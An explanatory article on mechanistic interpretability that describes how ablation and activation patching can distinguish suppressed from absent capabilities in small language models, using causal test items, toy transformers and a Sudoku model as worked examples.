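# Distinguishing suppressed from absent capabilities when ablating circuits in small language models

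## How ablation can separate a hidden capability from a missing one

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how such networks work by finding out what each part does. One of their basic tools is ablation, which means disabling part of the network and observing how its answers change. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) compares ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, where if damage to a brain region impairs a behaviour, that counts as evidence that the region was involved in it.

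A lesion study starts from a behaviour that was present before the damage, but a behaviour that was missing from the start is harder to interpret. When a small model gets a certain kind of question wrong, it may never have learned the skill, or it may have learned it but have a stronger habit, such as answering by familiar associations, that overrides it. A researcher who suspects such a habit can disable the components behind it and ask again. Right answers after the ablation are good evidence that the model already had the skill. Wrong answers are ambiguous, and interpreting them is most of the difficulty. The distinction matters in practice because a change of prompt or a small edit can bring out a hidden skill, while a missing one requires further training.

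Much of this work uses small models, from toy networks up to models with a few billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), partly to save compute. Testing a component usually takes a separate run of the model, so the compute needed grows with the number of components.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector starts the residual stream, a running record at each token's position that passes through every layer. At the end, the model computes its prediction of the next token from the stream.

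Two kinds of component work on the stream. Attention heads move information between positions: a head at the last word of a sentence can fetch something from a name ten words back and add it to the stream where the last word stands. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers say "feed-forward network") transform what is already at each position, and the single units inside them are neurons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write one layer's update as

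$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}) + \text{MLP}\big(x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l})\big),$$

where $x^{l}$ is the stream at layer $l$ and the formula leaves out a rescaling step. The plus signs are what make ablation practical. Every component adds its output to the stream, and the attention term is itself a sum over heads, so a researcher can take out one head's contribution and leave the other terms of that sum alone. Later layers then read an altered stream, of course, and may behave differently because of it.

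A circuit is a small set of components (heads, MLP layers, neurons, or the connections between them) said to carry out one behaviour. A much-studied behaviour is finishing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that search for circuits, found that GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with about 120 million parameters, gets 92% of such sentences right. To check a proposed circuit $C$, they ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the whole network $N$'s behaviour survives:

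$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component ablated. If the gap is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything ablated and 3 with only the circuit left running, then $f$ is 0.75. A high value shows that the circuit suffices for the behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that other circuits may suffice too.

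### Ablation and activation patching

To remove a head from a running model, researchers have to replace its output, because the next layer expects a vector of the usual length. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on some other input. Researchers can also delete or edit the component's weights, which affects every later run. The choice of method can change the result. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that mean ablation barely separated two sets of heads and switched to zero ablation.

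Ablation tests whether a model uses a component or piece of information but, as Geiger and colleagues stress, does not show how. Activation patching comes closer to showing how. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates it with capital cities. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations, the numbers its components produce. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", which gives "Berlin", and run that prompt again with one component's activation copied in from the France run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carried information that decides the answer.

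Resample ablation and patching are mechanically the same operation, and the literature uses the terms loosely. They differ in purpose. The borrowed value in an ablation only has to remove the component's contribution, whereas a researcher who patches chooses a value because it belongs to a particular other answer, then looks for that answer.

Patching and deletion can give different results for the same component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) explains why for an idealised network whose components' contributions add up. Suppose a component contributes 3 units towards "Paris" on the France prompt and nothing on the Germany prompt. Patching it from France into Germany moves the score by 3, and deleting it on the Germany prompt moves the score by 0. If the contributions are instead 5 and 4, the patch moves the score by 1 and the deletion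 moves it by 4 in the other direction. Patching measures the difference in a component's contribution between two prompts, while deletion measures its contribution on one, so neither result limits the other. An ablation with no visible effect therefore does not rule out the component's involvement. The paper is a single-author preprint, but this part is algebra that a reader can check.

### Four explanations for a wrong answer

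A model may answer wrongly after an ablation because it lacks the capability, because the capability is present but still suppressed, because the ablation removed something the capability depends on, or because the ablation damaged general machinery that the model needs to answer any question.

An absent capability is one for which the model has no working mechanism, so that removing interference cannot bring it out. GPT-2 small and arithmetic look like a case. Mueller and colleagues record 0% on sums of one- and two-digit numbers, where Llama-3.1 8B, a model some seventy times larger, gets 96%. (They also advise against analysing a mechanism in a model that cannot do the task well. An ablation cannot push a score below zero, one of several traps that *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) documents on the same small model.)

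A capability is suppressed when the model can carry it out with its present weights, but its context or another component keeps it from showing in the answer. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) gives an example from much larger models. In 300 ordinary stories and problem-solving answers, GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro never resolved the situation by non-causal means such as divine intervention or an unexplained coincidence. When asked for such resolutions, they produced them 80 to 87% of the time. The capability is modest, but it appeared when only the context changed and the weights stayed the same, which indicates suppression. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), a preprint, reports a similar result in causal reasoning. A model that made poor use of evidence from interventions did much better, with 7 hits in 9 cases, once the prompt no longer included observational records.

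Release means making a suppressed capability appear by changing the model's context, activations or weights. Changing weights requires the most care, because a large enough edit adds a new skill instead of uncovering an existing one.

The distinction between hidden and missing capabilities is older than language models. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition separate competence from performance and attribute many errors to limits of memory or attention. Millière and Buckner think this distinction may apply to language models too, but they also repeat the standard objection that a hypothesis about performance limits needs its own evidence, or it can be used to rescue any theory from any failure. Claims of suppression need evidence for the same reason, since anyone can say that a model that answered wrongly was suppressing the right answer. An ablation that releases the right answer provides that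 evidence.

Even an apparent release of a suppressed answer needs controls, because perturbing a network in any direction changes some answers and corrects a few. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a preprint on Minerva-7B, has a design worth copying. For 25 prompts on which the true answer seemed suppressed, it removed the false answer's direction from the residual stream. It then repeated the procedure with a random direction of equal length, the direction of an unrelated word, and the direction of the true answer itself. Two people graded the outputs of the main arms without knowing which arm each came from. Corrections count as release only to the extent that removing the false answer's direction produces more of them than the controls do.

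A capability can also stay suppressed after an ablation. The researcher may have disabled the wrong part, or other components may compensate for the lost one. This compensation is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports it in a 7-billion-parameter model, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses it to find the backup components.

The third explanation is that the capability depended on the ablated part. A head that supplies the habitual answer may also retrieve the names and quantities needed for a correct one. Millière and Buckner describe how individual neurons often help encode several concepts, so that ablating a component to remove one of its roles also removes the others. The ablation then removes the hidden capability along with the habit that masked it, and the researcher sees the model fail both before and after.

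General damage is easier to detect because it shows up elsewhere. The usual check is a matched control, which applies the same ablation to an equally large set of other components. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ablating heads that seemed to have specific roles in logic problems with ablating heads that had none. In the Qwen3 models, ablating the heads with specific roles hurt accuracy far more. In Mistral, ablating either group hurt accuracy badly, so the drop is weak evidence about logic. Part of such damage can come from the replacement value used in the ablation, which may feed misleading information to the rest of the network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this "spoofing".

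*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) shows how easily an answer disappears. It reports attempts to switch a model from one answer to another by weakening the features (patterns of activation with an apparent meaning) behind the first and strengthening those behind the second. On questions about the United States, the old answer disappeared in 92.8% of attempts with the chosen features and 83.4% with random ones. On questions about books, random features removed the old answer more often than the chosen ones did, 88.1% against 64.4%. (The paper calls the disappearance of an answer "suppression", which is not the sense used here.) The chosen features were better at producing the intended new answer on the American questions, where it appeared 31.4% of the time, against 4.6% with random features. The loss of an answer is therefore weak evidence about anything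 in particular, and what replaces it is more informative.

### Questions about seeing and questions about doing

This works only if the test includes questions that the model would answer differently using the habit than using the hidden skill. Causal questions work well because answers based on association often differ from answers based on causation.

Suppose it rains on three days in ten, and that people open umbrellas and the street gets wet exactly when it rains. Someone who sees open umbrellas can then be certain that the street is wet. This answers an associational question, which is what Y is likely to be given that X is observed. Now suppose the town pays everyone to walk about under an open umbrella whatever the weather. The street is still wet on three days in ten. This answers an interventional question, which is what happens to Y if X is set to a value. In the notation of the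 computer scientist Judea Pearl, $P(\text{wet} \mid \text{umbrellas}) = 1$ while $P(\text{wet} \mid do(\text{umbrellas})) = 0.3$. Rain is the confounder, a common cause that makes umbrellas and wet streets occur together even though opening umbrellas does not make the street wet. Joshi and colleagues set out Pearl's "ladder", which has association on the lowest rung, intervention on the next, and counterfactuals, about what would have happened in one particular case, above both. Evidence from a lower rung does not settle a question on a higher one.

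The umbrella story can serve as a conflict item, a test item on which association and causal effect give opposite answers. Streets tend to be wetter when umbrellas are open, but opening umbrellas doesn't make them wetter. The conflict can also run the other way. People who have just taken a tablet for fever are more likely than others to have a high temperature, but giving the tablets to feverish people lowers their temperature. On an agreement item, the two answers are the same. For example, a street-cleaning truck that sprays water is associated with wet streets and also makes them wet.

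The word "intervention" now has two uses. An ablation is an intervention on the model, where Joshi and colleagues list the prompt, the activations or features inside the network, and the weights as things an experimenter can change. The umbrella question concerns an intervention on the town. A researcher can put interventional questions to an untouched model and associational ones to a model with half its heads ablated. McGrath and colleagues treat a network as a causal graph and write ablation with Pearl's $do$, but they state that they are not claiming that networks learn to reason causally. Showing that a head causally affects the answer about umbrellas does not show whether the model has any grasp of what umbrellas cause.

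### Constant, redirected and scattered answers

A model's output after an ablation may be constant, redirected or scattered. Output is constant if the model gives the same answer whatever the question. It is redirected if the answer still depends on the question but follows a different rule. It is scattered if the answers vary without following any rule the tester can identify, so output classed as scattered may still follow a rule that nobody thought to check.

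Redirected output is the most informative of the three, because a model that follows a rule, even a wrong one, must still be reading the question and producing different answers to different inputs. Khemais gives conditions under which ablation should produce redirected output. In his idealised network, some components carry the information about which of two branches a computation should take. Two inputs that belong on opposite branches might have decision scores of +3 and −1, where the sign picks the branch. If the deleted components' contributions to the two scores cancel out and account for all of the difference between the scores, both inputs end up at the midpoint, +1, and take the first branch. The first input still comes out right, but the second is wrong every time, in a predictable way. A tester who knows in advance what the other branch would answer can recognise the switch, but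 one who records only accuracy would just see it drop to half.

Published papers do not always distinguish a hidden capability from a missing one. *SCALPEL* (2026) presents a method that edits weights to remove one capability, and reports that the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers then falls to about zero. In several of the Mary-and-John sentences the gap became negative, meaning the model preferred the wrong name, and the paper takes this as a sign that the ability is gone. That conclusion seems premature, because a model that cannot tell the two names apart should have no consistent preference between them. If it consistently prefers the wrong name, something in it still distinguishes them, perhaps a cruder rule such as repeating the name that appeared twice. A few negative gaps cannot settle the question, since a small bias towards particular names would also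 produce some. Claims worded this strongly are common in the field. Joshi and colleagues had language models grade 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged roughly half (47 to 54%, depending on the coding) to be worded more strongly than the method allowed.

Measuring the patterns takes little equipment. The first number is the share of the commonest answer, which is 100% for constant output. The second is the entropy of the answers,

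$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of answer $a$. It is 0 bits if the model always says "yes", 0.47 bits if it says "yes" nine times in ten, 1 bit for an even split between "yes" and "no", and 4 bits for sixteen equally common answers. With free-form answers, high entropy after an ablation is a first hint of scatter. On yes/no questions it is nearly useless for that purpose, because a model that gets every item right on a balanced test also has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. What tells the two apart is accuracy, counted separately for each type of item.

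### A test with 100 scenarios

Suppose a tester writes 100 scenarios like the umbrella story, 50 agreement items and 50 conflict items. In each set, the correct interventional answer is "yes" for 25 items and "no" for the other 25. The tester presents each scenario twice, once with the interventional question and once with the associational one. Six imaginary models would score as follows.

| What the model does | Interventional, agreement items (of 50) | Interventional, conflict items (of 50) | Interventional, overall | "Yes" answers to interventional questions (of 100) | Associational, agreement and conflict items |
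|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the association | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Always says "yes" | 25 | 25 | 50% | 100 | 25 and 25 |
| Answers at random | about 25 | about 25 | about 50% | about 50 | about 25 and 25 |
| Always inverts the association | 0 | 50 | 50% | 50 | 0 and 0 |
| Gives the causal answer to everything | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 and 0 |
| Answers each question as put | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 and 50 |

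Overall accuracy is the same for the first four rows, so it can't distinguish between them. For example, if an ablation makes a model that follows associations answer "yes" to everything, overall accuracy stays at 50%, as if the ablation had done nothing. The score on conflict items alone is also misleading, because it rises from 0 to 25, as if the ablation had partly uncovered a hidden capability.

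Splitting the scores by item type identifies the association-follower, which gets 50 correct on one type and 0 on the other. The "always yes" model scores 25 on each type, as does a random guesser on average, but their yes-rates differ, at 100 for the constant model and about 50 for the guesser. A random guesser will usually answer "yes" to between 40 and 60 of the 100 items and get between 18 and 32 correct in each half, so a score of 30 on the conflict items could easily come from guessing.

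Conflict items alone cannot distinguish a model that inverts the association from one that understands the causal effect, because both score 50 out of 50. On the agreement items, the inverting model scores 0 and the other scores 50. Inversion is a real possibility when researchers alter the components behind an association. The interventions in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, for example, multiply a feature's contribution by a negative number, whereas a plain ablation would multiply it by zero. Multiplying by a negative number could well reverse a preference. If it did, a team that tested only conflict items would wrongly conclude that the intervention had fully released a hidden capability.

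The associational questions distinguish the last two rows of the table. A model that now answers every question causally gets full marks on the interventional set but fails all 50 conflict items on the associational set, where the question is only what tends to go with what. For example, it answers that open umbrellas are no sign of a wet street. Whatever the ablation released, the model no longer tells the two kinds of question apart, and the ablation may have replaced one fixed way of answering with another. Only a model that scores 50 and 50 on both sets is taking account of which kind of question it got.

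Real models' scores fall between the rows of the table. A score of 50 on agreement items and 25 on conflict items could come from a model that reasons causally about half the conflict scenarios and follows association on the rest, or from one that defaults to the associational answer and guesses whenever it detects a conflict. Repeating the items in different words helps distinguish these cases, because guesses tend to change with the wording, while answers from a working rule should stay the same.

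### What a constant answer leaves open

A constant "yes" after an ablation is what we would expect if the capability were absent. If nothing in the model computes the effects of actions, then removing the associational habit leaves nothing to make the answer vary with the question, so the model outputs its default word every time.

A broken answering mechanism would look the same. The model might work out the right answer but fail at the last step, producing "yes" regardless. This last step can greatly affect a score. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 small answered only 6% of four-option questions correctly, even though the answer was in the prompt. Always choosing the same letter would have scored about 25% if the right letters were evenly spread. So the model presumably failed to produce a letter at all most of the time, and its score is little evidence of whether it could find the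 colour of the box.

The tester can check some of this by looking at the scores behind the answers. If damage has added 3 units in favour of "yes" to every item, a model whose yes-minus-no gap was −1 on one question and +1 on another now shows +2 and +4. It answers "yes" to both, but the gap is still larger for the question whose correct answer is "yes". Unrelated yes/no questions and the associational half of the test also help. A model that says "yes" to every interventional question but still scores 50 and 50 on the associational ones can apparently read a scenario and say "no", so a broken answering mechanism is unlikely. The ablation may still have removed a part the causal computation depended on, or left a second source of suppression in place. One well-controlled release is enough to show that a capability is present, but a constant output, however many questions it covers, supports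 absence only as far as the tester has ruled out the other explanations.

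## A toy transformer that switches to a second rule

Khemais, whose idealised network predicts redirected output, also trained small transformers on a task where the tester always knows what answer the second rule would give. Khemais published these experiments in August 2026, and they still need independent replication, unlike the algebra.

### One lookup task with two query formats

Each input lists three key-value pairs of symbols in random order and ends with a query made of a marker and one more symbol. The network has to output the value that goes with the queried key. One marker means that the symbol is the key itself, and the other means that the key has been encoded with a fixed substitution that replaces every symbol with a different one. In the second case, the network has to undo the substitution before looking up the value.

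Suppose the pairs are P–3, Q–7 and R–5, and the code writes P as Q, Q as R and R as P. (Khemais's networks use the same eight symbols for keys and values, and the digits here only make the example easier to follow.) A plain query for Q's value shows Q, and a coded query shows R. The right answer to both is 7. A network can make systematic errors by following either the literal rule, which reads every symbol as written, or the inverted rule, which decodes every symbol, even in plain queries.

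| Query | Right answer | Literal rule | Inverted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain marker, Q | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Coded marker, R | 7 | 5 | 7 |

A network that always applies the literal rule gets every plain query right and every coded query wrong, and one that always applies the inverted rule does the opposite. Both score 50% on an even mix of queries, so the tester has to look at the wrong answers. A network that picked at random among the three listed values would answer 5 to the coded query about a third of the time, whereas a network on the literal rule always answers 5. Khemais scored only queries for which the wrong rule gives a definite answer that differs from the right one.

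Khemais calls it a "collapse" when a network falls back on one rule for both formats. The answers still depend on the listed pairs and on the symbol in the query, so the term does not mean that the output is constant, only that the network no longer switches rules between formats.

### How a deletion removes the choice between rules

A conditional, in plain words, is a computation that treats some inputs one way and other inputs another way. Formally, Khemais writes the network's final residual stream for an input $x$ as

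$$F(x) = F_0(x) + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, v_i .$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction in the stream, $\alpha_i(x)$ is how far the input pushes the stream in that direction, and $F_0$ is the rest of the computation. A direction together with its strength is a carrier, and in the trained networks the carriers are in particular heads and MLPs. A score then selects the rule, which in this task is the network's score for the literal answer minus its score for the inverted one. A positive value means the network reads the query literally. A working network has a positive score $g_A$ on a plain query and a negative score $g_B$ on the coded query for the same value.

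Deleting a set of carriers subtracts something from both scores. Let $\bar q$ be the average of the two amounts, and let $\Psi$ be the difference between the two inputs that the rest of the network still carries. After the deletion the scores are

$$\bar s - \bar q + \tfrac{1}{2}\Psi \;\text{ (plain)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar s - \bar q - \tfrac{1}{2}\Psi \;\text{ (coded)}, \qquad \text{where } \bar s = \tfrac{1}{2}(g_A + g_B).$$

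According to the collapse theorem, both scores equal the midpoint $\bar s$ exactly when $\bar q$ and $\Psi$ are both zero. In the earlier example, +3 and −1 both moved to their midpoint, +1.

No trained network meets these conditions exactly, but the formula also shows what happens when they are violated. Two deletions can both stop the network from choosing between the rules, yet leave it following opposite ones. For example, scores of +5 and −3 have a midpoint of +1. A deletion with $\bar q = 0.2$ and $\Psi = 0.4$ moves them to +1 and +0.6, so the network reads both queries literally. A deletion with $\bar q = 2$ and the same $\Psi$ moves them to −0.8 and −1.2, so the network inverts both.

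Khemais assumes that the carriers' contributions add up, that deleting one leaves the others unchanged, and that the score depends linearly on the final stream. The last assumption holds exactly in these toy networks, because they lack the normalisation step that usually precedes a transformer's output. The second fails in any ordinary transformer. An MLP reads the stream after the heads in its layer have written to it, so deleting a head also changes what the MLP computes.

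### Results from five trained networks

The five networks each have four layers, with four heads and an MLP per layer, for 20 components in total. All five reached at least 95% accuracy on both formats before any ablation. To find the carriers, Khemais patched each component from one format's run into the other's and kept those that moved the score at least a quarter of the way. Khemais then deleted from the carriers' weights only the directions in which their outputs differ between formats, at most six per network. The first deletion targeted only the strongest carrier in the first layer, the second targeted both carriers in that layer, and the third targeted all carriers in the network.

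| Network | Inverted answers on plain queries (highest rate) | Literal answers on coded queries (highest rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Instance 2 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Seed 11 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Seed 22 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Seed 33 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Seed 44 | 0.93 | 0.977 |

Each figure is the best of two or three deletions, so the two figures in the same row can come from different deletions. The baselines Khemais checked before the deletions were 0. Khemais counts four networks as collapsing onto one rule and seed 44 as collapsing onto both. A fairer count is three clear collapses out of five, because no deletion in seeds 11 and 22 brought either wrong rule up to half of the answers.

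Only the seed 44 network showed both collapses. Deleting a single direction from one first-layer head made the network give the inverted answer on 93% of plain queries, while it still answered 96.3% of coded queries correctly. Deleting that direction along with the carrier directions of the same layer's MLP made the network give the literal answer on 97.7% of coded queries, while it still answered 99.7% of plain queries correctly.

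### Why the larger deletion reversed the error

Under the formula, a larger deletion can subtract a lopsided amount and move both scores past zero. If deletion only caused damage, deleting more should instead have produced more inverted answers, or noise. For the larger deletion in seed 44, Khemais measured an average removal of 6.3 units, against a midpoint only 4.2 units from zero. Because the head-only deletion left the network inverting, the midpoint was presumably near −4.2, and the larger deletion must have pushed both scores up to around +2.1, on the literal side.

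Khemais also points to the dependence between the two components. Editing the head changes the MLP's input, which changes whatever remains of the MLP's output by an amount that the additive model leaves out. This explanation is compatible with the first, since the change may be part of what made the removal lopsided. The experiment does not show how much each contributed.

The theory is better at explaining such cases afterwards than at predicting them. Khemais tested 39 deletions across the five networks, with 120 pairs of queries for each deletion. The violations were small enough on only 10% of the pairs to guarantee which rule would survive, although the scores ended up on the midpoint's side on 44.5%. Seed 44's head-only deletion met this condition on 71.7% of its pairs, more than any other deletion, and the larger deletion met it on 0.8%. The idealised model tended to predict the answers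 less accurately when the interaction between components was larger (a rank correlation of −0.83). However, Khemais withdrew a proposed cut-off for the size of the interaction after it misclassified 9 of the 39 deletions.

A second toy task produced more reversals. In one format the network must give a key's value, and in the other it must give a value's key. Khemais trained one network on this task and found eight cases in which enlarging a deletion reversed the collapse, but they involved only 2 of the 60 pairs tested. The network's output was partly scattered after some of the larger deletions, with up to 47.5% of answers following neither rule.

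In a pretrained model too, a larger ablation can do less harm than a smaller one. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) ablates heads in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task by replacing each head's output with its output on a sentence without a repeated name. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit cut the model's preference for the right name by 4.75 units, while ablating all 144 heads cut it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 units in favour of the right name when the circuit is running, but push 1.08 units towards the wrong name when it is ablated.

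### What the surviving rule shows about the lost one

After the head-only deletion, seed 44 still answers coded queries correctly, which takes both decoding and lookup. It also decodes the symbols in plain queries, where it should not. The network has kept both abilities but no longer uses the marker to choose between them.

The larger deletion leaves more doubt, because two explanations would produce the same answers. The network still looks up values correctly, but it no longer decodes, and the literal rule needs no decoding. The deletion may have fixed the choice at "literal" and left the decoding mechanism intact but unused, in which case decoding is a suppressed capability. Or the directions removed from the MLP may have been part of the decoding itself.

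To help determine whether decoding is suppressed or absent, a researcher could add a fixed vector to the edited network's residual stream on every query, chosen to push the choice of rule back towards decoding. Because the vector is the same every time, it carries no information about which symbol a query shows. If the network again answered coded queries correctly across many different symbols, the decoding would have to come from machinery still in the network. Khemais's experiments do not include this test.

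If a model switches to a second rule after an ablation, its answers are therefore good evidence that it has the capabilities that rule requires, but weak evidence about whether it has others. The same applies to a model that answers causal questions by association after an ablation. It can do so without working out what an action would cause, so its answers don't show whether it is able to work that out.

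### When patching and deletion disagree at one site

The second theorem formalizes the earlier distinction between patching and deletion. Patching carrier $i$ from the plain run into the coded run changes the coded query's score by $\beta_i(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B))$, where $\beta_i$ is the carrier's weight in the score, $x_A$ is the plain query and $x_B$ is the coded one. Deleting the carrier on the coded query changes the score by $-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$. The proof assumes only that the carriers add and that the score is linear. Each patch alone can therefore switch the rule even when no single deletion does.

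In a small example adapted from Khemais's construction, patching either of two carriers can switch the network's rule, but the network needs only one of them to decode. Each carrier adds +1 to the score on a plain query and −0.6 on a coded one, and the rest of the network adds +0.2 to either score. The network reads a query literally if the score is positive and decodes it if the score is negative. The plain query scores +2.2 and the coded one −1, so the network handles both correctly. Patching either carrier from the plain run into the coded run raises the coded score to +0.6, and the network switches to the literal rule. Deleting either carrier raises the coded score only to −0.4, so the network still decodes. Deleting both leaves each query at +0.2, and the network reads both literally.

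Khemais found the disagreement in another network trained on the original task, where patching only the output of the first-layer MLP was enough to switch the rule. The patch moved the score a median of 104% of the distance to its value in the other run and flipped the answer on 85% of 20 test pairs. Deleting the relevant directions at the same site left 57% of the answers in the affected format correct. Correct and literal answers together made up 99.3% of the total, so nearly all the errors followed the predicted rule. A researcher who had only patched might have called this MLP the switch between the rules, without seeing that the network still chose correctly more than half the time after the deletion.

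The disagreement comes from the value that replaces the component, not from the fact that one method edits activations and the other edits weights. Khemais proves that removing a direction from a single component's activation has exactly the same effect as removing it from that component's output weights, and the measured difference was below a hundred-thousandth of a unit.

Dependence between components can also cause a disagreement. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the activations of one name-copying head in both directions. Copying its normal activation into the run on the altered sentence raised the preference for the right name by 2.6 units. Copying the altered activation into the normal run lowered it by only 0.3. If the components' contributions were additive, the two changes would be equal in size, because both swaps exchange the same two activations. They differ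 because the head's effect depends on the rest of the model, including other heads that compensate for it.

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared two ways of ablating each attention and MLP layer in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They either replaced the layer's output at the last token with its output on another prompt or set it to zero. When GPT-2 small recalled facts, swapping the first MLP layer's output was 2.3 times as disruptive as zeroing it, measured by the mean squared change in the score. This layer ranked first among the model's 24 by their swap-based method but ninth by zero ablation. In one example, replacing the layer's output on "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output on a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from the model's first choice to its 95th. On the Mary-and-John task, zeroing the same layer did more harm than swapping, so neither method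 is always more sensitive.

A patch that changes the answer therefore shows that a component can control the answer, which is weaker than showing that the model needs the component. Joshi and colleagues find that papers often make the stronger claim with evidence only for the weaker one. As a practical step towards fixing this, they endorse testing in both directions, by restoring a component in a corrupted run and by corrupting it in a normal one.

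### The companion test on a pretrained model

Khemais built the toy networks to contain a conditional. In a companion preprint, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) looked for the same behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that nobody trained to contain one. The test needed pairs of prompts for which the model clearly prefers opposite answers. Of the four candidate tasks chosen in advance, only indirect object identification gave such pairs for all five sets of words. The two prompts in a pair differ in who gives the item to whom. For Mary and John, the model preferred the right name by 8.20 units on one prompt and 6.37 on the other.

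For each pair of names, Khemais searched 364 heads and MLP layers for up to six components that transfer the answer when patched at the same time. All five resulting circuits included the same head in layer 25. Khemais then set each circuit to zero, with the following results.

| Names | Share of the score difference that patching carries over | Share of the score difference left after zeroing | Gap between patching and ablation effects |
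|---|---|---|---|
| Mary/John | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.678 |
| Alice/Bob | 0.963 | 0.224 | 0.489 |
| Sarah/Tom | 0.999 | 0.168 | 0.546 |
| Anna/Mike | 1.000 | 0.761 | 0.852 |
| Lucy/Sam | 0.673 | 0.396 | 0.224 |

Patching and ablation gave different results on every pair. The gap was largest for Anna and Mike, where patching six components transferred the whole answer, but zeroing the same six left 76% of the difference between the prompts in place. Such a circuit is enough to change the answer, but much of the model's ability to tell the prompts apart lies outside it. These results are consistent with the theory but don't test it closely, because the theorem doesn't predict how large the gap should be and applies to one carrier at a time, while these figures compare whole circuits.

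The evidence for a collapse is weaker. In the theory, the scores for both inputs have to end up on the same side of zero, but the published ratios show only how far apart the scores remain. For Mary and John, a ratio of 0.245 leaves the scores about 3.6 units apart. They could be +1.8 and −1.8, and both answers would still be right. The ablation was also cruder than in the toy networks, because it zeroed whole components instead of removing a few directions.

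The formula for interacting components did not carry over either. It covers a head and the MLP in the same layer, but two of the five circuits contained no MLP, and in the other three the head and MLP that Khemais tested came from different layers. The interactions there ranged from 7 to 33% of the combined separate effects. For components in two layers, the part of the interaction that crosses between layers is

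$$R = s_{12} - s_1 - s_2 + s_0,$$

where $s_0$ is the intact model's score, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores after each edit alone, and $s_{12}$ is the score after both. If one edit lowers the score by 2, the other by 1 and both together by 5, then $R$ is −2. In the toy networks the median size of this cross-layer part was 0.59 units, larger than the median total interaction of 0.30, because it often partly cancelled the interactions within layers. Khemais derives an exact expression for $R$ but no usable limit on its size, so the theory cannot yet predict what deleting components from several layers will do.

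The measurements also cover only the difference between the two names' scores, so they would not show whether a third word had overtaken both. Even if the model did output "Mary" for both prompts, those two prompts alone could not show whether the output was constant ("Mary" for every prompt) or redirected (following a different rule, such as outputting whichever name comes first). Telling these apart would require prompts with other names in other orders.

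## What pretrained models answer after an ablation

Some experiments record what the model answers after an ablation, not only that it no longer gives the right answer. Sudoku is a convenient first example because its rules determine whether a replacement answer is valid. The Sudoku model below has learned only the puzzle, but it is a transformer that researchers can ablate in the same way as a pretrained language model.

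### A Sudoku model that plays the other forced move

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on the written-out steps of 2.7 million Sudoku solutions. Each token places one digit in one cell, so the model's next-token prediction is its next move. The model solves 97.5% of new puzzles.

The ablation concerns forced moves, where the digits already in a cell's row, column and box leave only one possibility. The last MLP layer has 91 neurons that respond to forced moves, one or two for each of the 81 cells. When only one digit remains possible for a cell, its neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for that cell by almost the same amount. This makes the model more likely to fill that cell now but barely affects which digit ranks first. Earlier layers have usually determined the digit already, since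 the right one ranks first among the nine in 98.8% of cases before the last MLP runs.

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested 1,000 boards with two forced moves. They took the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill and replaced their output with its average. The probability of that move fell by 0.59 on average and its score by 11.4 units, while the score of the other forced move rose by 0.66. They infer that the probability passed to the other move. They don't tabulate this, but the scores support it. Together, the two changes shift the gap between the moves' scores by about 12.06 units, which divides the odds of the first move against the second by $e^{12.06}$, or roughly 170,000. Odds of 60 to 40 in favour of the first move would become about 1 to 115,000. A third move could have taken much of the probability only if its score had risen a lot.

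To find the second forced move, the model still has to read the board, rule out digits by row, column and box, and pick a cell with one digit left. An ablation that damaged this general skill should have hurt performance on both moves. A tester who scored only the first cell would have seen a correct answer disappear and might have concluded that the model could no longer find forced moves.

The ablation changes only the last MLP, so the earlier ranking of the digits stays the same, usually with the right digit first. The model's knowledge of the lost answer is therefore suppressed rather than absent. A researcher could check this with the test proposed for the toy network, by adding the same amount to the scores of all nine digits for the cell and seeing whether the right digit becomes the model's answer.

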